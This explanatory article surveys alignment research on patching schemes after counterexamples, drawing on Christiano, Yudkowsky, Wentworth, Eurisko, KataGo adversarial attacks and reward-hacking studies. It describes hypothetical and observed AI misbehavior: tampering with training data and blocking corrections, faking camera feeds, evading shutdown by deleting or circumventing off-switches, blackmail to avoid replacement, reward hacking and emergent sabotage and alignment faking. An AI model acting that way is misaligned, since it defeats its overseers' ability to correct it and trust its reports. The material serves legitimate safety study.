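# Patching an alignment scheme after each counterexample, or abandoning the approach

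## Patches, counterexamples and approaches in alignment research

An alignment scheme is a specific proposal for making an AI system do what its designers intend. It might set out what data to train the system on, who scores its behavior, and how training uses the scores. Alignment researchers spend much of their time looking for cases in which a scheme fails. When they find one, they can change the scheme to handle it, or conclude that the idea behind the scheme is wrong and work on something else.

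A failure is a counterexample to an alignment scheme only if the designers carried out the scheme as written and the AI still behaved badly. A server crash, for example, reveals little about the scheme. Many counterexamples concern systems that nobody has built yet, so they are failure stories (plausible sequences of events that end badly) rather than formal proofs or observed failures.

Paul Christiano, who ran the language model alignment team at OpenAI and then the Alignment Research Center (ARC), described one such case on the podcast AXRP in 2021. An AI runs a warehouse. A data center collects records of how well deliveries went and uses them as training data, but the AI replaces the real records with better-looking ones. The developers notice, repair the data and add a training example that marks the tampering as bad. The AI may learn from that example to leave the records alone, but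 it may also learn to prevent any such correction from reaching the data center again. That would be a "nearest unblocked strategy", meaning the option most similar to a forbidden one that the prohibition doesn't cover.

The added training example is a patch, a change to a scheme in response to one counterexample. An approach is the idea shared by a class of schemes. If the developers stopped relying on the records and sent inspectors to the warehouse instead, they would have a new scheme but arguably the same approach, since the AI would still learn from somebody's measurement of results. To abandon the approach, they would have to do something quite different, such as reading the AI's internal computations to find out what it is aiming at.

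Counterexamples can come from people or from an AI asked for criticism. In August 2026 the AI developer Anthropic described research on automating the whole cycle of proposing a fix, running the experiment and checking that it holds up in new situations. Anthropic chose failures that public benchmarks can score, such as deception. A scheme that exists only on paper, for a future system, has no benchmark, so a person has to decide whether the AI's criticism describes a real failure, which may get hard. Christiano (2026), in *Returning to ARC*, warns that people may become unable to tell AI assistants that have found a real threat from those raising false alarms.

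### Three algorithms and the stories that broke them

Christiano (2021), in *My research methodology*, describes his work as alternating between proposing a plausible alignment algorithm and looking for a plausible story about how it fails. He is concerned with "egregious misalignment", in which an AI strategically deceives people and resists their attempts to correct it. He also rejects an algorithm if he can tell a story in which it is uncompetitive, meaning so much weaker or costlier than ordinary AI that developers would be under pressure to abandon it. Without the requirement to be competitive, the problem would be too easy, because an AI that does almost nothing is safe.

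His first algorithm relies on human feedback. An AI watches the world through cameras and acts through motors. Developers train one model to predict what the cameras will show after a given series of actions. They show the predicted videos to people and train another model to predict how highly people rate them. In use, the AI searches for plans whose predicted videos earn high ratings.

The failure story assumes that the video-predicting model understands the world better than the raters do. Some plans will then gain influence in ways that the model understands but people can't see. An AI with that influence could take over the cameras and feed them fake video. Because fake video can look better than anything that could really happen, the search selects it. Christiano filled in details to check whether the story was coherent. For example, the AI might change some configuration files to open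 a security hole, then send an innocent-looking email that recruits an outside attacker. He thought this kind of failure was pretty likely eventually, but far from certain. For his purposes, the story only had to be consistent with what he knew about the world.

In the next algorithm, iterated amplification, developers train AI assistants to help the raters, for instance by pointing out a consequence of a plan that a rater missed. Christiano groups it with several related approaches, including AI debate, in which AI systems argue against each other before a human judge. His second story is meant to break all of these approaches.

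In that story the AI learns its picture of the world from a huge amount of video by gradient descent, which adjusts a model step by step until its predictions fit the data. The model can predict things that no camera shows, such as what code is running on a certain computer, and those predictions are worth money. But the search that produced the model was far bigger than any computation the AI can do when it answers a question, and it had too many intermediate results for the AI to memorize. So no assistant can break the work into pieces and explain it to a person. If the developers refuse to use a model that they cannot check, less careful competitors overtake them. If they do use it, the plan to hack the cameras becomes a threat again, because it is carried out off-screen, where the assistants cannot help anyone look.

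Imitative generalization is Christiano's answer to this. Beth Barnes (2021), in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA 'Learning the Prior')*, explains the idea, which she worked on with him at OpenAI, through photographs of dogs. Suppose every husky in a labeled collection stands on snow, while a second, unlabeled collection has some huskies on grass. A neural network may pick up the rule that white pixels in the lower half of a picture mean "husky". The rule fits the first collection perfectly and fails on the second. Barnes's method searches instead over written instructions, z, that a person could follow, and scores each candidate:

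score(z) = log prior(z) + Σ log P(label | image, z)

The prior is how plausible a person finds the instructions on their own. The sum, taken over the labeled pictures, measures how well a person following the instructions would predict the labels. Models that imitate human judgments supply both numbers, since nobody could rate so many candidates by hand. The snow rule and a rule about a large, fluffy, wolf-like dog score equally on the sum, but people find the dog rule far more sensible, so it wins. People then use the winning instructions to label the second collection.

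For a powerful AI, z would have to be a model of the world that people could understand and use to tell whether someone had hacked the cameras. How to write such a z was an open question, and Barnes called the method more of a research proposal than an algorithm.

Christiano admitted that his first story against imitative generalization was exotic. In it, the AI learns to model the world as atoms and predicts everything else by simulating them. It can read the video data directly from the simulated atoms of the computer that stores the video. This atomic model is the z in Barnes's score, and it already predicts the data. A further statement about which atoms make up a person, or about whether a camera shows the truth, lowers the prior and adds nothing to the sum, so the search leaves it out. People end up with a model that predicts the video but doesn't help answer the question they cared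 about.

The story failed because the computer that runs the AI is part of the world that the AI would have to simulate, and no computer can run a detailed physical simulation that includes itself. Christiano then revised the story so that it didn't depend on simulating atoms. A real AI would have to take shortcuts in reasoning about some parts of the world, but the shortcuts could still work at a lower level than human concepts do, or in alien terms. Statements in human terms would again reduce the prior and add nothing to the sum. He judged that this version could probably happen, and went back to improving or replacing the algorithm. Refuting a counterexample therefore does little to support a scheme if the refutation depends on a detail that the story doesn't need.

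If Christiano can't think of a story in which an algorithm fails, he specifies the algorithm in more detail, because a concrete algorithm is easier to break. If every algorithm looks doomed and he has no new one, he rechecks the failure stories for contradictions, and may adopt an explicit assumption about the world that rules some of them out. In December 2021, ARC's *Eliciting latent knowledge*, on getting models to report what they know, recast the procedure as a game between a "builder" who proposes training strategies and a "breaker" who constructs counterexamples.

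### Worst-case and typical-case standards

Christiano rejected all three algorithms under a worst-case standard, by which one plausible failure story, however unlikely, is enough to reject a scheme. He uses this standard largely because it is quicker to think of one way for an algorithm to fail than to find out how it behaves in general, and because a scheme that survives has a good chance of working whatever future AI looks like. He put the chance of finding such a scheme at 25–50%. Buck Shlegeris's *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* (2021) compares this attitude to that of cryptographers, who assume that an eavesdropper reads every message. They know this is usually false, but a method that keeps messages private under that assumption will also do so under milder ones.

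A commenter on *My research methodology* compared this standard with a typical-case one, under which researchers look hard for ways the scheme could fail and are satisfied once failure no longer seems the most likely outcome. Christiano wrote that Geoffrey Irving, a colleague at OpenAI, was probably never as worried as he was about the limits of amplification, partly because Irving wanted a method good enough to work in practice.

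The camera story was enough for Christiano to rule out human feedback in 2021. Under a typical-case standard, whether it does so depends on how far the AI's understanding exceeds that of the people checking it. Evan Hubinger (2025), in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, argues that as long as a person can read a transcript of what a model did and tell whether something is wrong, developers can find problems and fix them. He judged that the models of late 2025 were still safely in that range. Someone who accepted his judgment could have kept using human feedback and treated the camera story as a warning about later systems. Once a system's actions become too complex for reviewers to follow, or its faults too subtle for them to catch, the story rules out human feedback under either standard.

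In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano later estimated a 20–30% chance that existing methods for alignment and control break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman. This estimate covers only whether the methods could work in principle, and Christiano thinks developers may still implement them too poorly to prevent an AI takeover. Methods that will probably hold up meet the commenter's typical-case standard but fail the worst-case one. Requiring only that failure not be the most likely outcome looks lenient, since it would allow a one-in-four chance of a catastrophe like losing control of AI.

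The appropriate standard depends partly on where the danger comes from. Shlegeris separates two situations that he thinks researchers often confuse. When an AI is searching for a gap in a scheme, a rare gap is as bad as a common one, because the AI will probably find it. When the worry is that training might happen to produce a bad model, the training process is not aimed at causing harm, so what matters is how common bad models are among those it could produce. The camera story is an example of the first situation. Few plans involve hacking a camera, but a search for the highest-rated video favors those that do.

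A builder who claims only that a plan will probably succeed still has to answer counterexamples. Abram Demski (2022), in *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion*, points out that the game also works with such claims. If the builder thinks a counterexample is improbable, they have to state the assumptions that make it so, and the breaker can attack those.

### Patch or new algorithm?

Christiano presents three algorithms, but one could almost as well call them one algorithm and two large patches. Amplification keeps the human raters and adds assistants. Imitative generalization changes what the training process searches for, and may still use the assistants to help people understand what it finds. In a comment on the post, Wei Dai asked whether Christiano had previously counted imitative generalization as a form of iterated amplification.

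The researcher Rohin Shah began another exchange there by asking how to tell that a failure story is compelling enough to switch algorithms. Christiano wrote that "there aren't clean lines" between big changes to an algorithm and a new algorithm. His own view of amplification had changed gradually. Until mid-2017 he thought something like it might work without too many big changes, but by early 2018 he thought it needed more fundamental extra ingredients.

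Since the labels are this loose, it is more useful to ask which step of a failure story a change removes. Assistants address the case where a rater overlooks a consequence that someone could have explained, but not Christiano's second story, which depends only on knowledge that nobody can explain piece by piece.

Patches can also conflict with each other. In *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2018) complained that Christiano's replies answered individual objections but seemed to make other difficulties worse. He could not see a single, consistent way to fill in the details that would make the whole scheme work. Answering each counterexample separately would not settle that complaint, because the answers might not be compatible.

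### Two ways to go wrong

A researcher who has a counterexample to an alignment scheme can err by patching a hopeless approach or by abandoning a sound one. Demski sees the builder and the breaker as partners, with the breaker there to stop people from trusting a plan that cannot work and the builder there to stop them from dismissing a workable one.

A commenter on Demski's post thought that in practice the game favors the breaker, because people accept one speculative danger after another until they are exploring a tiny, contorted part of the possible solutions. The commenter gave the example of an AI that already knows a good deal about the world and is rewarded for approaching diamonds but not other objects. A breaker will say that the AI may come to care about the reward process instead of diamonds, and people usually conclude that basic reinforcement learning (training by reward) won't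 work. The commenter wanted to know which training conditions would make the AI care about diamonds and which would make it care about the reward, and thought that experiments on existing models could substantially reduce the uncertainty.

Demski replied that a builder is free to answer a counterexample with that kind of argument, and that a researcher who gets stuck should return to proposals that had looked unpromising. He agreed that the commenter might have noticed a real tendency to treat counterexamples as conclusive and forget to return to the proposals, but he suspected that the flaw was in how he himself applied the method.

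## Why a blocked failure returns in a similar form

The AI in Christiano's warehouse might react to a correction by preventing later corrections from reaching the data center. Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks designers should expect this kind of reaction whenever they penalize bad behavior one case at a time. He explains why in *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an article on Arbital, a website of technical explanations.

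Suppose an AI picks whichever available option scores highest on a utility function, a rule that gives each outcome a number. Call the function in round i Uᵢ. The best option the AI can find, Xᵢ, turns out to be something its designers don't want. They write a penalty, Pᵢ, that is meant to cover whatever is bad about Xᵢ, and the AI now maximizes

Uᵢ₊₁ = Uᵢ − Pᵢ

For a while the best option under Uᵢ₊₁ looks acceptable. Then the AI becomes more capable and can think of new options. The highest-scoring one, Xᵢ₊₁, closely resembles Xᵢ but falls just outside the penalty. The designers write Pᵢ₊₁, and the cycle starts again. The utility function still rewards whatever made Xᵢ score well, and options that share that feature tend to be similar to Xᵢ.

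Yudkowsky's illustration is an AI whose goal is human happiness, defined in terms of brain states. At first it organizes files, tells jokes and helps landladies take out the garbage. Its programmers give it more computing power, and it starts planning to give people heroin. They subtract 100 points for any event in which the AI administers heroin. The next rounds go like this:

| The AI's new plan | The programmers' patch |
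|---|---|
| Give people cocaine | Penalize every drug on the official list of prohibited drugs |
| Invent a happiness drug that isn't on the list | Penalize the AI for forcing any psychoactive drug on people |
| Build a separate machine to administer heroin | Extend the penalty to machines in general |
| Pay people to administer heroin | Extend it to all involuntary use of drugs that produce happiness, while sparing the better parts of psychiatric hospitals |
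| Advertise heroin so that people take it voluntarily | Penalize AIs for persuading people to use drugs |

The AI goes back to taking out the garbage, and all seems well. It keeps getting smarter until the programmers can no longer edit it against its will. Then it notices that it could alter people's brains to produce extreme amounts of natural opiates, and then look after their twitching bodies.

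The story assumes favorable conditions for the programmers. They see every plan in time, and until the last step the AI neither deceives them nor stops them from changing its goal. Yudkowsky grants that the story might even end well if the AI kept checking new plans with its users indefinitely, but he wouldn't want to rely on that.

### Counting the rounds

Suppose the AI scores heroin at 100, cocaine at 99, a new drug at 97 and honest help at 60, and each patch removes one option. The AI first picks heroin. After the first patch it picks cocaine, so anyone who checked only for heroin would call the patch a success. After the second it picks the new drug, and after the third it settles on honest help. The number of patches needed is the number of bad options that score higher than the best acceptable one. The first patch lowers the score of the AI's choice by one point, the second by two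 and the third by 37.

If the AI becomes more capable and discovers five more bad options, which score 120, 98, 96, 94 and 61, the designers need five more patches, making eight in all. A thousand new options of this kind would need a thousand patches. A fixed penalty can also be too small. Subtracting 100 points reduced heroin's score to zero, but a larger heroin scheme that scored 170 would still have 70 points after the penalty, and would beat honest help.

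Broader patches reduce the number needed. Suppose there are 20 drugs and four ways to get them into people, which makes 80 plans. Blocking each plan separately takes 80 patches. Blocking each drug takes 20, blocking each method takes four, and a single rule against giving people drugs blocks all 80 plans. Yudkowsky's programmers learn to write broader rules as they go, but the plan that defeats them, altering people's brains, is not one of the 80.

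These numbers imply only that there may be another bad option above 60. Whether it will resemble the one just blocked depends on what the options have in common.

### When the argument applies

Yudkowsky expects the problem when three conditions hold. First, the AI must be searching for ways to reach a goal, so that it can find another route when designers block one. Second, the domain must be rich, meaning that the blocked option has too many relevant neighbors for the designers to be sure of describing them all. Third, the designers must lack an exact definition of what they value in that domain.

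Tic-tac-toe is not rich, so a designer who forbids a program to play in the center can check that none of the other eight squares is strategically almost the same. Chess is rich, but its rules define exactly which final positions are wins. People can't identify every good move, but they don't have to keep patching a chess program's criterion for success, because it is already correct. Yudkowsky adds that a very early program might have kept throwing its queen onto the right edge of the board for some strange reason, and that forbidding this could well have led it to throw the queen onto the left edge.

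He also points out that when a law bans a profitable practice, people usually switch to a close variant that the wording doesn't cover. He admits that people who obey the law are a poor model of an algorithm, but they do meet the conditions.

Christiano replied in a comment that he largely agreed, but he read the argument as a refutation of particular approaches, such as building an AI that pursues an explicitly written goal. He thought an AI that maximizes something subject to an improvised penalty was so clearly doomed that probably no one would build one. He argued that if people want to maximize something they can't define, they have to build a system that doesn't maximize anything explicitly defined. He suspected that some AI researchers who said the problem wasn't real meant much the same thing.

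Yudkowsky answered that he expected advanced AIs to meet the search condition, because they would take the maximum of something over a rich set of options. He bet that this would also be true of Christiano's alternative, approval-directed agents, once somebody worked out the architecture in more detail. Such an agent takes the action it expects its overseer to approve of most, which is still a search if there are many actions to choose from. In Christiano's own camera story, a search for high human ratings ends with fake video. Christiano's reply does limit what the argument proves, because the argument doesn't apply to a scheme without a hard search. A designer who relies on that reply has to show that the scheme has no such search.

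Researchers still patch objectives, at least in modest systems. In *Alignment Flywheel-Guided Suppression Patching for Interactionless Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Malomgré and Simoens (2026) take a learned reward function and lower it only around behavior that users or automatic checkers have flagged. The usual alternative is a shield, which monitors and restricts a system's actions while it runs. A shield is stronger and takes effect at once, but it has to repeat its check each time, which takes substantial resources if the check needs a simulator or a human reviewer. A patched reward stores the judgment so that the system can reuse it. Malomgré and Simoens describe their patch as a soft correction and don't present it as a formal safety shield. The reward just outside the patched area stays much the same, and by Yudkowsky's argument, the next failure should occur there.

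### Two sources of patch resistance

Someone who calls a difficulty patch-resistant, in the sense of Arbital's *Patch resistance*, predicts that it will reappear somewhere else after most simple fixes, though it may still be solvable. Most alleged cases come from one of two sources.

One reason is instrumental convergence, the tendency of very different goals to make the same intermediate steps useful. Whatever an AI's goal is, it will usually achieve more of it if nobody switches it off. Suppose its designers write a shutdown function into its code, and the AI deletes the function once it can modify itself. They subtract a million points for deleting the function or preventing it from working, so the AI writes a new function that reboots it after the shutdown. They then subtract a million points for operating after a shutdown, so it builds a separate agent to pursue its goals while it is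 off.

The designers in this example can state what they want in a sentence. Their patches fail because the AI still has a reason to keep its work going, and each penalty only shifts its search to another way of doing so. A lasting fix would have to address that reason, and researchers have since proved theorems about how far any design can do this.

The other source of recurring failures is complexity of value, the thesis that what people care about is too detailed for any short description to capture. For example, an AI built to produce smiles proposes attaching metal pins to people's lips. Its designers change the goal to producing the brain states that have usually led to smiles, and it proposes heroin. They exclude artificial drugs, and it proposes genetically modifying people to produce their own opiates. They explain that happiness should come from the events that naturally cause it,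 and it proposes putting everyone in a simulated world.

An AI could go through that whole sequence while cooperating fully with its designers. The designers keep supplying short descriptions of what they want, and the best outcome under a short description is almost never a good outcome under the long one they have in mind. Yudkowsky compares this to the word "poisonous", which feels simple although the set of molecules it covers has a very complicated boundary. An instruction to make people happy, but not in some weird and worthless way, also feels simple although the set of outcomes it covers is complicated.

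AI researchers have run into patch resistance before. For example, a burglar alarm going off is evidence of a burglar, unless you learn that there was an earthquake, which can also set it off. When researchers represented everything in formal logic, they tried to express this with rules and exceptions, but the logics grew more intricate and they kept finding new special cases. The patching ended when somebody found a representation that fitted the problem. Causal models represent what causes what, and with what probability, so they can handle the whole pattern compactly.

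Yudkowsky doesn't expect human values as a whole to have a simple core, because he thinks they have many independent parts and getting one right doesn't help with the others. He is more hopeful that some narrower set of safety properties has a simple core, and suggests that alignment research could be seen as the search for such a set. A commenter on the article thought that patch resistance was common in all kinds of theoretical research. In the commenter's view, every approach to a hard problem has at least one thing that doesn't quite work, and researchers generally can't get past it until they understand it.

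### Learning the rule behind the patches

Stuart Armstrong, another alignment researcher, suggested that an AI might work out what its patches have in common. In his example, a cleaning robot rushes through its job and knocks over a white vase, so its designers forbid it to break white vases. It then breaks a blue one, and soon the designers have to add a rule about black vases with cloisonné enamel. A person who saw the first few rules would guess that the designers don't want any vases broken, and Armstrong wanted the robot to make the same guess. It would then treat each patch as an example of what is prohibited instead of a full definition. He pointed out that even the rule about white vases requires some learning, since the robot has to apply it in every location and every kind of light.

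Armstrong hoped that an AI given enough varied patches could infer prohibitions quite unlike any of them, such as one against imprisoning small children. He left open whether this could work or whether the AI would learn to manipulate the people who write the patches.

How a patch generalizes depends largely on which rule is simplest. A rule against breaking vases is simpler than one against breaking white vases, so a learner that favors simple rules will generalize in the right direction. But if a person rewards an AI by pressing a button, the idea that reward comes from the button is often simpler than anything the person had in mind, and it fits the examples just as well. Yudkowsky doubted that any set of labeled examples people could produce would cover all the ways an outcome can be bad. Researchers can now measure how far trained systems generalize from their patches.

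Yudkowsky prefers lists of permitted strategies to lists of forbidden ones. An AI would choose among approved kinds of strategy, instead of among all conceivable strategies except those already ruled out. In the toy example, a list containing only honest help needs no patches, even after a thousand new drugs become available.

The list also excludes welcome surprises. A new cure for a disease would have to wait until somebody approved it, and an AI restricted this way might fall too far behind its competitors to satisfy Christiano. Somebody also has to describe the permitted kinds of strategy. If telling jokes is on the list, the AI can search for jokes that make people want heroin. Yudkowsky asks for "conservative" categories, which here would have to include ordinary jokes but not strange ones.

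### Eurisko and the fleet tournament

In the early 1980s Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford, used a program called Eurisko to enter a fleet-design tournament for the science-fiction game Traveller. Alignment researchers tell the story as a real case of an AI that kept finding nearby unblocked strategies, where the patches were changes to the tournament rules.

Players designed fleets under long, complicated rules, and most battles depended more on the designs than on tactics. The game's designers had calculated that about 20 enormous ships would be best, and most entrants in 1981 brought something close to that. In *EURISKO*, Lenat describes a fleet of 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armored, with many small weapons. One ship was so tiny and agile that no reasonable enemy could hit it. In the final, the opponent surrendered after Lenat explained that if Eurisko's side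 were losing, it could leave this ship in the front line, withdraw the others for repair, and restart the battle as often as necessary.

Eurisko had found gaps in the rules rather than principles of naval warfare. For instance, a hit on a ship's crew reduced it to the next lower power of ten. Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so the first hit left 100, which was still enough to run the ship.

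The organizers banned repairs, which made the unhittable ship almost useless. They also restricted a trick that Lenat reports in a companion paper, *Nature of Heuristics II*. The rules required each fleet to hold back a share of its tonnage as fuel carriers. Eurisko's heuristics led to the idea of using warships for this, so that damaged ships at the front could trade places with fresh ones at the rear. From 1982 the trade was slower. Lenat writes that the rule changes created more loopholes than they removed. One new loophole involved a ship that sank itself when damaged so that it wouldn't reduce the whole fleet's agility.

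Eurisko's fleet won again in 1982 with a design close to the reverse of the year before, in which most of the ships were very fast and had no armor. The two designs shared a general rule of thumb that the best design is nearly, but not quite, extreme. The failure returned after the patch, as Yudkowsky's argument predicts, but the new fleet was hardly the most similar option that the new rules allowed. Some of the new options also had a different origin from those in his argument, because they came from the patches themselves, which interacted with the rest of the rules in ways that the organizers hadn't foreseen.

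The popular version also gives the program too much credit. After every 12 hours or so of machine time, Lenat went through Eurisko's results, removed heuristics that looked wrong and rewarded ones that looked good. He gave himself 60% of the credit for the 1981 victory and Eurisko 40%. Lenat never released the source code, as *Replicating Douglas Lenat's Traveller TCS win with publicly-known techniques* points out, so the details come mainly from his papers.

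The tournament meets Yudkowsky's condition about exact definitions for Lenat's aims but not for the organizers'. Lenat wanted to win, the rules defined winning exactly, and Eurisko did what he wanted. The organizers had expected more sensible fleets, but their rules didn't require them.

### Whether patching can keep up with capability

Patch resistance leads Yudkowsky to expect that if designers had to patch an AI until it worked at one level of capability, it will break badly at a much higher level. In the toy example, this happens when five new bad options appear. The designers could still write five more patches if they recognize each bad option and can change the AI before it does something irreversible. The happiness story ends in disaster because the programmers lose the ability to edit the AI.

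In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, John Wentworth (2022) gives reasons to doubt that designers will recognize the bad options. In most technical fields, people try a design, see what goes wrong and fix it. Wentworth thinks humanity probably survives if alignment can be handled this way, and that researchers who want to reduce the risk should therefore mostly study the cases where it can't.

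Sometimes a fix hides the failure. For example, a software executive rewards developers for reducing the number of error messages on a dashboard. They stop reporting errors, and the software fails silently. Wentworth argues that training on human feedback has the same effect. It corrects some faults, but it also favors behavior whose faults human reviewers systematically miss. This can happen even if the AI isn't clever or trying to deceive anyone.

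In other cases, people miss a problem that nobody is hiding because they don't know what to look for. Wentworth imagines asking an AI for a cheap fusion generator and getting one that works perfectly. He never thinks to ask whether it could easily be turned into a bomb, so the AI never mentions it. Leaded gasoline was a real failure of this type. It made engines run more smoothly, and a test would have had to run for decades on a large scale to reveal the harm.

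Wentworth also quotes an earlier post in which Christiano argues that trial and error can show what persuades Bob to vote for Alice, but not how to help Bob find out whether he should. Christiano predicted that people would keep up for a while by improving their measures and adding "ad-hoc restrictions", until the job became too complex for human reasoning.

Yet Christiano is more hopeful about learning from failures than this suggests. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) accepts that companies can probably build valuable AI products without solving alignment, so events won't force them to solve it in time. He also accepts that people have to get alignment right on the first "critical" try, a phrase that Joe Carlsmith (2024), in *on first critical tries in ai alignment*, ties to the first point, if there is one, at which AIs could disempower humanity if they tried.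 But Christiano rejects the further claim that failures before that point teach nothing. He expects researchers to learn a great deal from toy models of misalignment and from ordinary experiments. He also expects developers to keep training AIs as their intelligence gradually increases, so that no training method has to keep working through one drastic leap.

Christiano thinks researchers can prepare for hidden failures by studying deceptive AI in advance. If they don't solve deception, they lose regardless of what other problems it was hiding, but solving it would let them see those problems and work on them. This is a good answer to the worry that an AI will conceal its faults. It helps less with the fusion generator case, where the AI would have told the truth if anybody had asked.

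Max Harms (2025), in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?*, made a rough estimate of the odds. He imagined a fairly powerful AI that mostly accepts correction, in the hands of extremely careful developers who try to improve it step by step. He gave a 25% chance that a sudden jump in capability would doom them, 50% for deception and 70% for confusion about what they were aiming at. If the three dangers are independent, the chance of escaping them all is

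0.75 × 0.5 × 0.3 ≈ 11%

Harms called this thinking out loud. He considered the project reckless and likely to fail, and objected only to Wentworth's certainty that it would.

Wentworth replied that rewarding an AI for looking as if it accepts correction puts no direct pressure on how it thinks. Harms compared the developers to a teacher, for whom each test a student passes is some evidence that the student understands algebra, especially if the test is harder or the teacher is out of the room. Wentworth thought that people who measure an easy substitute for something hard to observe are usually wrong about what they are measuring, and would do better to ignore the result. That seems too strong as a general rule, but the teacher does have an advantage over the developers, because anyone who knows algebra can check the answers.

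Experience with language models in 2025 favored Christiano's side. Jan Leike (2026), in *Alignment is not solved*, reports that simple fixes at Anthropic worked very well. A colleague made some additional training data and prompts to stop models from taking harmful actions, such as blackmailing people to avoid replacement. The behavior fell to essentially zero with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025 and remained there as of January 2026. Over the same months, results also improved on Anthropic's broader measure of alignment, in which one AI tries to provoke bad behavior and another judges the result. Leike calls this measure very imperfect.

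So at least one patch kept working in a more capable model. Even so, Leike called this alignment "on easy mode" because, as Hubinger also argued, people could still check the models' output. Once they can't, he expects the work to feel like improving a score on a test that nobody can inspect or fully trust. Moving to models whose output people can't check is a much larger step than moving from one Claude model to the next, and Yudkowsky's prediction is about that kind of step.

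Hubinger suggests preparing for it with "model organisms", models that researchers deliberately make misaligned in a known way. Because the researchers know what is wrong with such a model, they can tell whether a fix has worked. They may later have to rely on these tests alone when deciding whether to trust a training method, but the tests are useful only to the extent that the planted faults resemble those that arise on their own. According to Tom Reed's summary of a June 2026 interview for the 80,000 Hours Podcast, Geoffrey Irving thought that AI companies' alignment plans might work, but that there was no compelling evidence they would keep working through the transition beyond human-level AI. He expected that full superintelligence could arrive within two to three years.

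## What happened when trained systems were patched

Most of the AIs in Yudkowsky's argument don't exist yet, but researchers have patched some real systems and then looked for the next failure. One careful test used KataGo, the strongest open-source program for the board game Go. KataGo learned mainly by playing against itself and is far better than any human.

Tony Wang and colleagues trained a second program purely to beat KataGo, as they describe in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022). This adversary won 97% of its games against a 2022 version of KataGo, although human amateurs could beat the adversary. It got KataGo to form a ring of stones around a small enemy group, then captured the ring, which KataGo hadn't detected was in danger. One of the researchers learned to do the same without a computer's help and beat several superhuman programs.

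### Three defenses for a Go program

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, expected Go to be an easy place to fix such a problem. An attacker can only make legal moves, and a program doesn't have to play worse to become harder to exploit. The ring attack is also simple enough that a beginner can learn to defend against it. The team tested three defenses by training new attackers against each defended program. The attackers could play unlimited games against a frozen copy of the program but had no access to its weights.

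KataGo's developer had already built the first defense. From December 2022, a small share of KataGo's practice games (0.08% at first) started from hand-written positions that showed the ring attack. The patched program never lost to the original adversary. Tseng and colleagues then trained that adversary further against the patched program, and its win rate rose to 92%. The extra training used 8% as much computing power as the defense, and the new attack was a slight variant of the old one.

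For the second defense, the researchers alternated between attack and defense for nine rounds. In each round KataGo learned to beat the latest attacker, usually in more than 95% of games, and could still beat the earlier ones.

The third defense replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighborhoods. KataGo's developer had suggested that this might be why the program misjudged large rings. Tseng and colleagues trained a new program from scratch with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly.

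New attackers beat all three. Their win rate depended on how far the defended program searched before each move, measured in "visits". KataGo plays at a superhuman level with about 64 visits or more.

| Defense | New attack | Visits | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written positions (December 2023 version) | Gift | 512 | 91% |
| Hand-written positions (December 2023 version) | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
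| Hand-written positions (May 2024 version) | Ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds | Ring, from the last round's attacker | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds | Ring, from a separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds | Ring, from the same separate attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly gives away two stones, and a rule against repeating positions then stops it from taking one back. The developer added examples of this attack and of a newer ring attack to KataGo's training in February 2024. The researchers still found another ring attack that beat the May version.

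Most of the reliable attacks were rings, as we would expect from the argument about nearest unblocked strategies. An attacker that starts from an old ring attack will naturally end up close to it, but the separately trained attacker started from an early program that didn't use rings and still found a ring attack. The new rings differed from the old ones in size, position and what lay inside them. People find them all about equally easy to defend against, but what KataGo learned about one kind carried over poorly to the next.

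The patches did make KataGo harder to beat. At 4,096 visits, the original adversary won 97% of its games against the unpatched program, while the separate attacker won only 4% against the program that had been through nine rounds. Over those nine rounds, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing power as defending against them. Tseng and colleagues think that a large enough collection of attacks might make a Go program fully robust, and that the way to build that collection is to find attacks faster.

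Replacing the network with a transformer was a much bigger change than adding a few positions, but it didn't remove the cause of the weakness. The transformer lost 2.5% of its games to the original adversary, which had never trained against it. Self-play remains a likely cause, since a program that only plays copies of itself may never face an opponent that attacks rings, though the cause may be deep learning more generally. The test doesn't show whether patching or replacement works better, because the transformer was a weaker player and wasn't trained against attacks.

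Go also differs from the alignment problem in Yudkowsky's story, where the AI itself finds the gaps. In Go, an outside attacker looked for gaps in a program that stayed the same, and a company that notices an attack can update its system. The Go results are strong evidence that training on examples of a failure can leave close variants open, even in a system with superhuman ability. They are weaker evidence about whether an AI would look for those variants.

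### Changing what a hack means

Reward hacking is closer to Yudkowsky's story. Many language models learn to write code through reinforcement learning, in which an automatic grader scores each attempt. A model hacks the reward when it gets a high score without doing the task, for example by making the grader's tests pass with a program that doesn't work.

The easiest patch for reward hacking is to ask the model not to do it. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tried this in 2025, and MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) reprints some of the results. With the original prompt, METR saw reward hacking in 80% of attempts. When the prompt asked the model to use only methods the task's designer had probably intended, the rate was 95%. The increase may be chance, but the request clearly didn't solve the problem, since an instruction given after training doesn't undo the training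 that rewarded hacking.

MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic tried changing the training instead. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), they took a model trained only to predict text, taught it about some reward hacks, and trained it on real Anthropic coding tasks where those hacks worked. The model learned to hack, as expected, but it also did things nobody had rewarded, such as cooperating with malicious users, pretending to share its developers' aims, and trying to sabotage code, including the code for the study.

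Ordinary safety training on chat conversations made the model behave well in chats, but the model stayed misaligned in tasks where it acted on its own over many steps. More varied safety training worked better, and so did preventing the hacks.

The researchers also tried "inoculation prompting", which meant adding a line to the training prompt that presented reward hacking as acceptable. The model still hacked in more than 99% of cases, but its other misbehavior fell by 75–90%. A likely explanation is that a model that hacks against people's wishes is practicing rule-breaking, so training strengthens whatever it has learned about rule-breakers in general. Hacking no longer breaks a rule if the prompt permits it.

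So the remedy stops hacking from leading to general misconduct. The model still cheats on coding tasks, and the developers have to deal with that separately.

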